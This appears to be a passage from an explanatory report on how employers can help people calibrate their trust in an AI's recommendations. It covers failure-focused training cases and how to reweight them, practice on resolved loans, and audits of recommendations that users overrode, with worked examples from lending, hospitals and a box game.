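Suppose a failure region holds 5% of cases, and the AI always fails there and nowhere else. To see three failures, a user needs an average of 3/0.05 = 60 random cases. If the employer draws half of the cases from the region, the user needs an average of only 3/0.5 = 6.

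| | Random cases | Half from the failure region |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cases to see three failures | 60 | 6 |
| Cases for a 95% chance of three failures | 124 | 11 |
| Average error rate she sees | 5% | 50% |

The main drawback, shown in the last row, is that chosen cases can make failures seem much more common than they are. Suppose a user starts out believing that the AI is right 90% of the time, with a weight of ten cases. If she sees three successes and three failures and treats them as typical, her estimate falls to 75%. Given the payoffs of the box game, she should then override every answer, which earns her nothing. She would have earned 3 cents a trial by skipping the training and accepting every answer, and she could earn 3.8 cents by learning exactly where the AI fails.

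The employer can reduce this problem by telling her how it chose the cases and giving her the AI's overall accuracy separately. It could also correct the count by weighting the cases. In this example, cases from the region are ten times as common in training as in normal work, so each should count as a tenth of a case. The other cases are about half as common as usual, so each should count as 1.9. Three failures and three successes then become 0.3 and 5.7, which gives the true error rate of 5%. Software could do this calculation, which few people would do in their heads.

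Cases with known answers help most when outcomes take years to arrive. A lender can run the current version of the AI on loans that ended long ago, so users learn what mistakes it makes now. The lender should avoid loans that the developer used to train the AI, because an AI usually does better on those. Behzad and colleagues' AI was right on 90% of its training cases but only 80% of new ones.

Practice on past loans won't help with self-employed applicants, though, if the lender has turned most of them down and so doesn't know whether they would have repaid.

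The experiments in this section used cases with known answers in training sessions and games, not during people's normal work. One reason to spread such cases through normal work is that the Stall Catchers players' opinion of the assistant rose after the feedback stopped, even though the assistant had not changed. Occasional known-answer cases might have corrected their opinion, but no group in that experiment received any.

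### Audits of overridden recommendations

Someone who overrides an AI too often needs to find out when the advice she rejected was right. Her employer could check a random sample of that advice and show her the results.

Even a few results could undo the hot stove effect. For example, the box-game worker gave up on the AI for large squares. If one early failure had lowered her estimate from 85% to 68%, four audited successes in a row would raise it to 82%, just above the break-even point. If the employer checked one override in ten, those four checks would take about 40 overrides. People seem to update more slowly than this, so it would probably take longer.

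An audit is easiest when the outcome exists whatever the user decides. A hospital can keep the AI's diagnosis, even if the doctor rejected it, and compare it with the final one. Child protection agencies may be able to use hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did, to learn something about families that nobody investigated. These records would still miss harm that never led to a hospital visit.

A lender who refused a loan might still learn whether the applicant repaid another lender, but applicants who got a loan elsewhere may be safer borrowers than those who didn't.

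What the user learns also depends on how the employer reports the results. If she hears only that an audit found the AI was right in 50 of the 100 recommendations she overrode, she learns little about what to change. If the employer adds that the AI was right on 45 of the 50 large squares but only 5 of the 50 small circles, she can start accepting its answers on the squares and keep overriding it on the circles.
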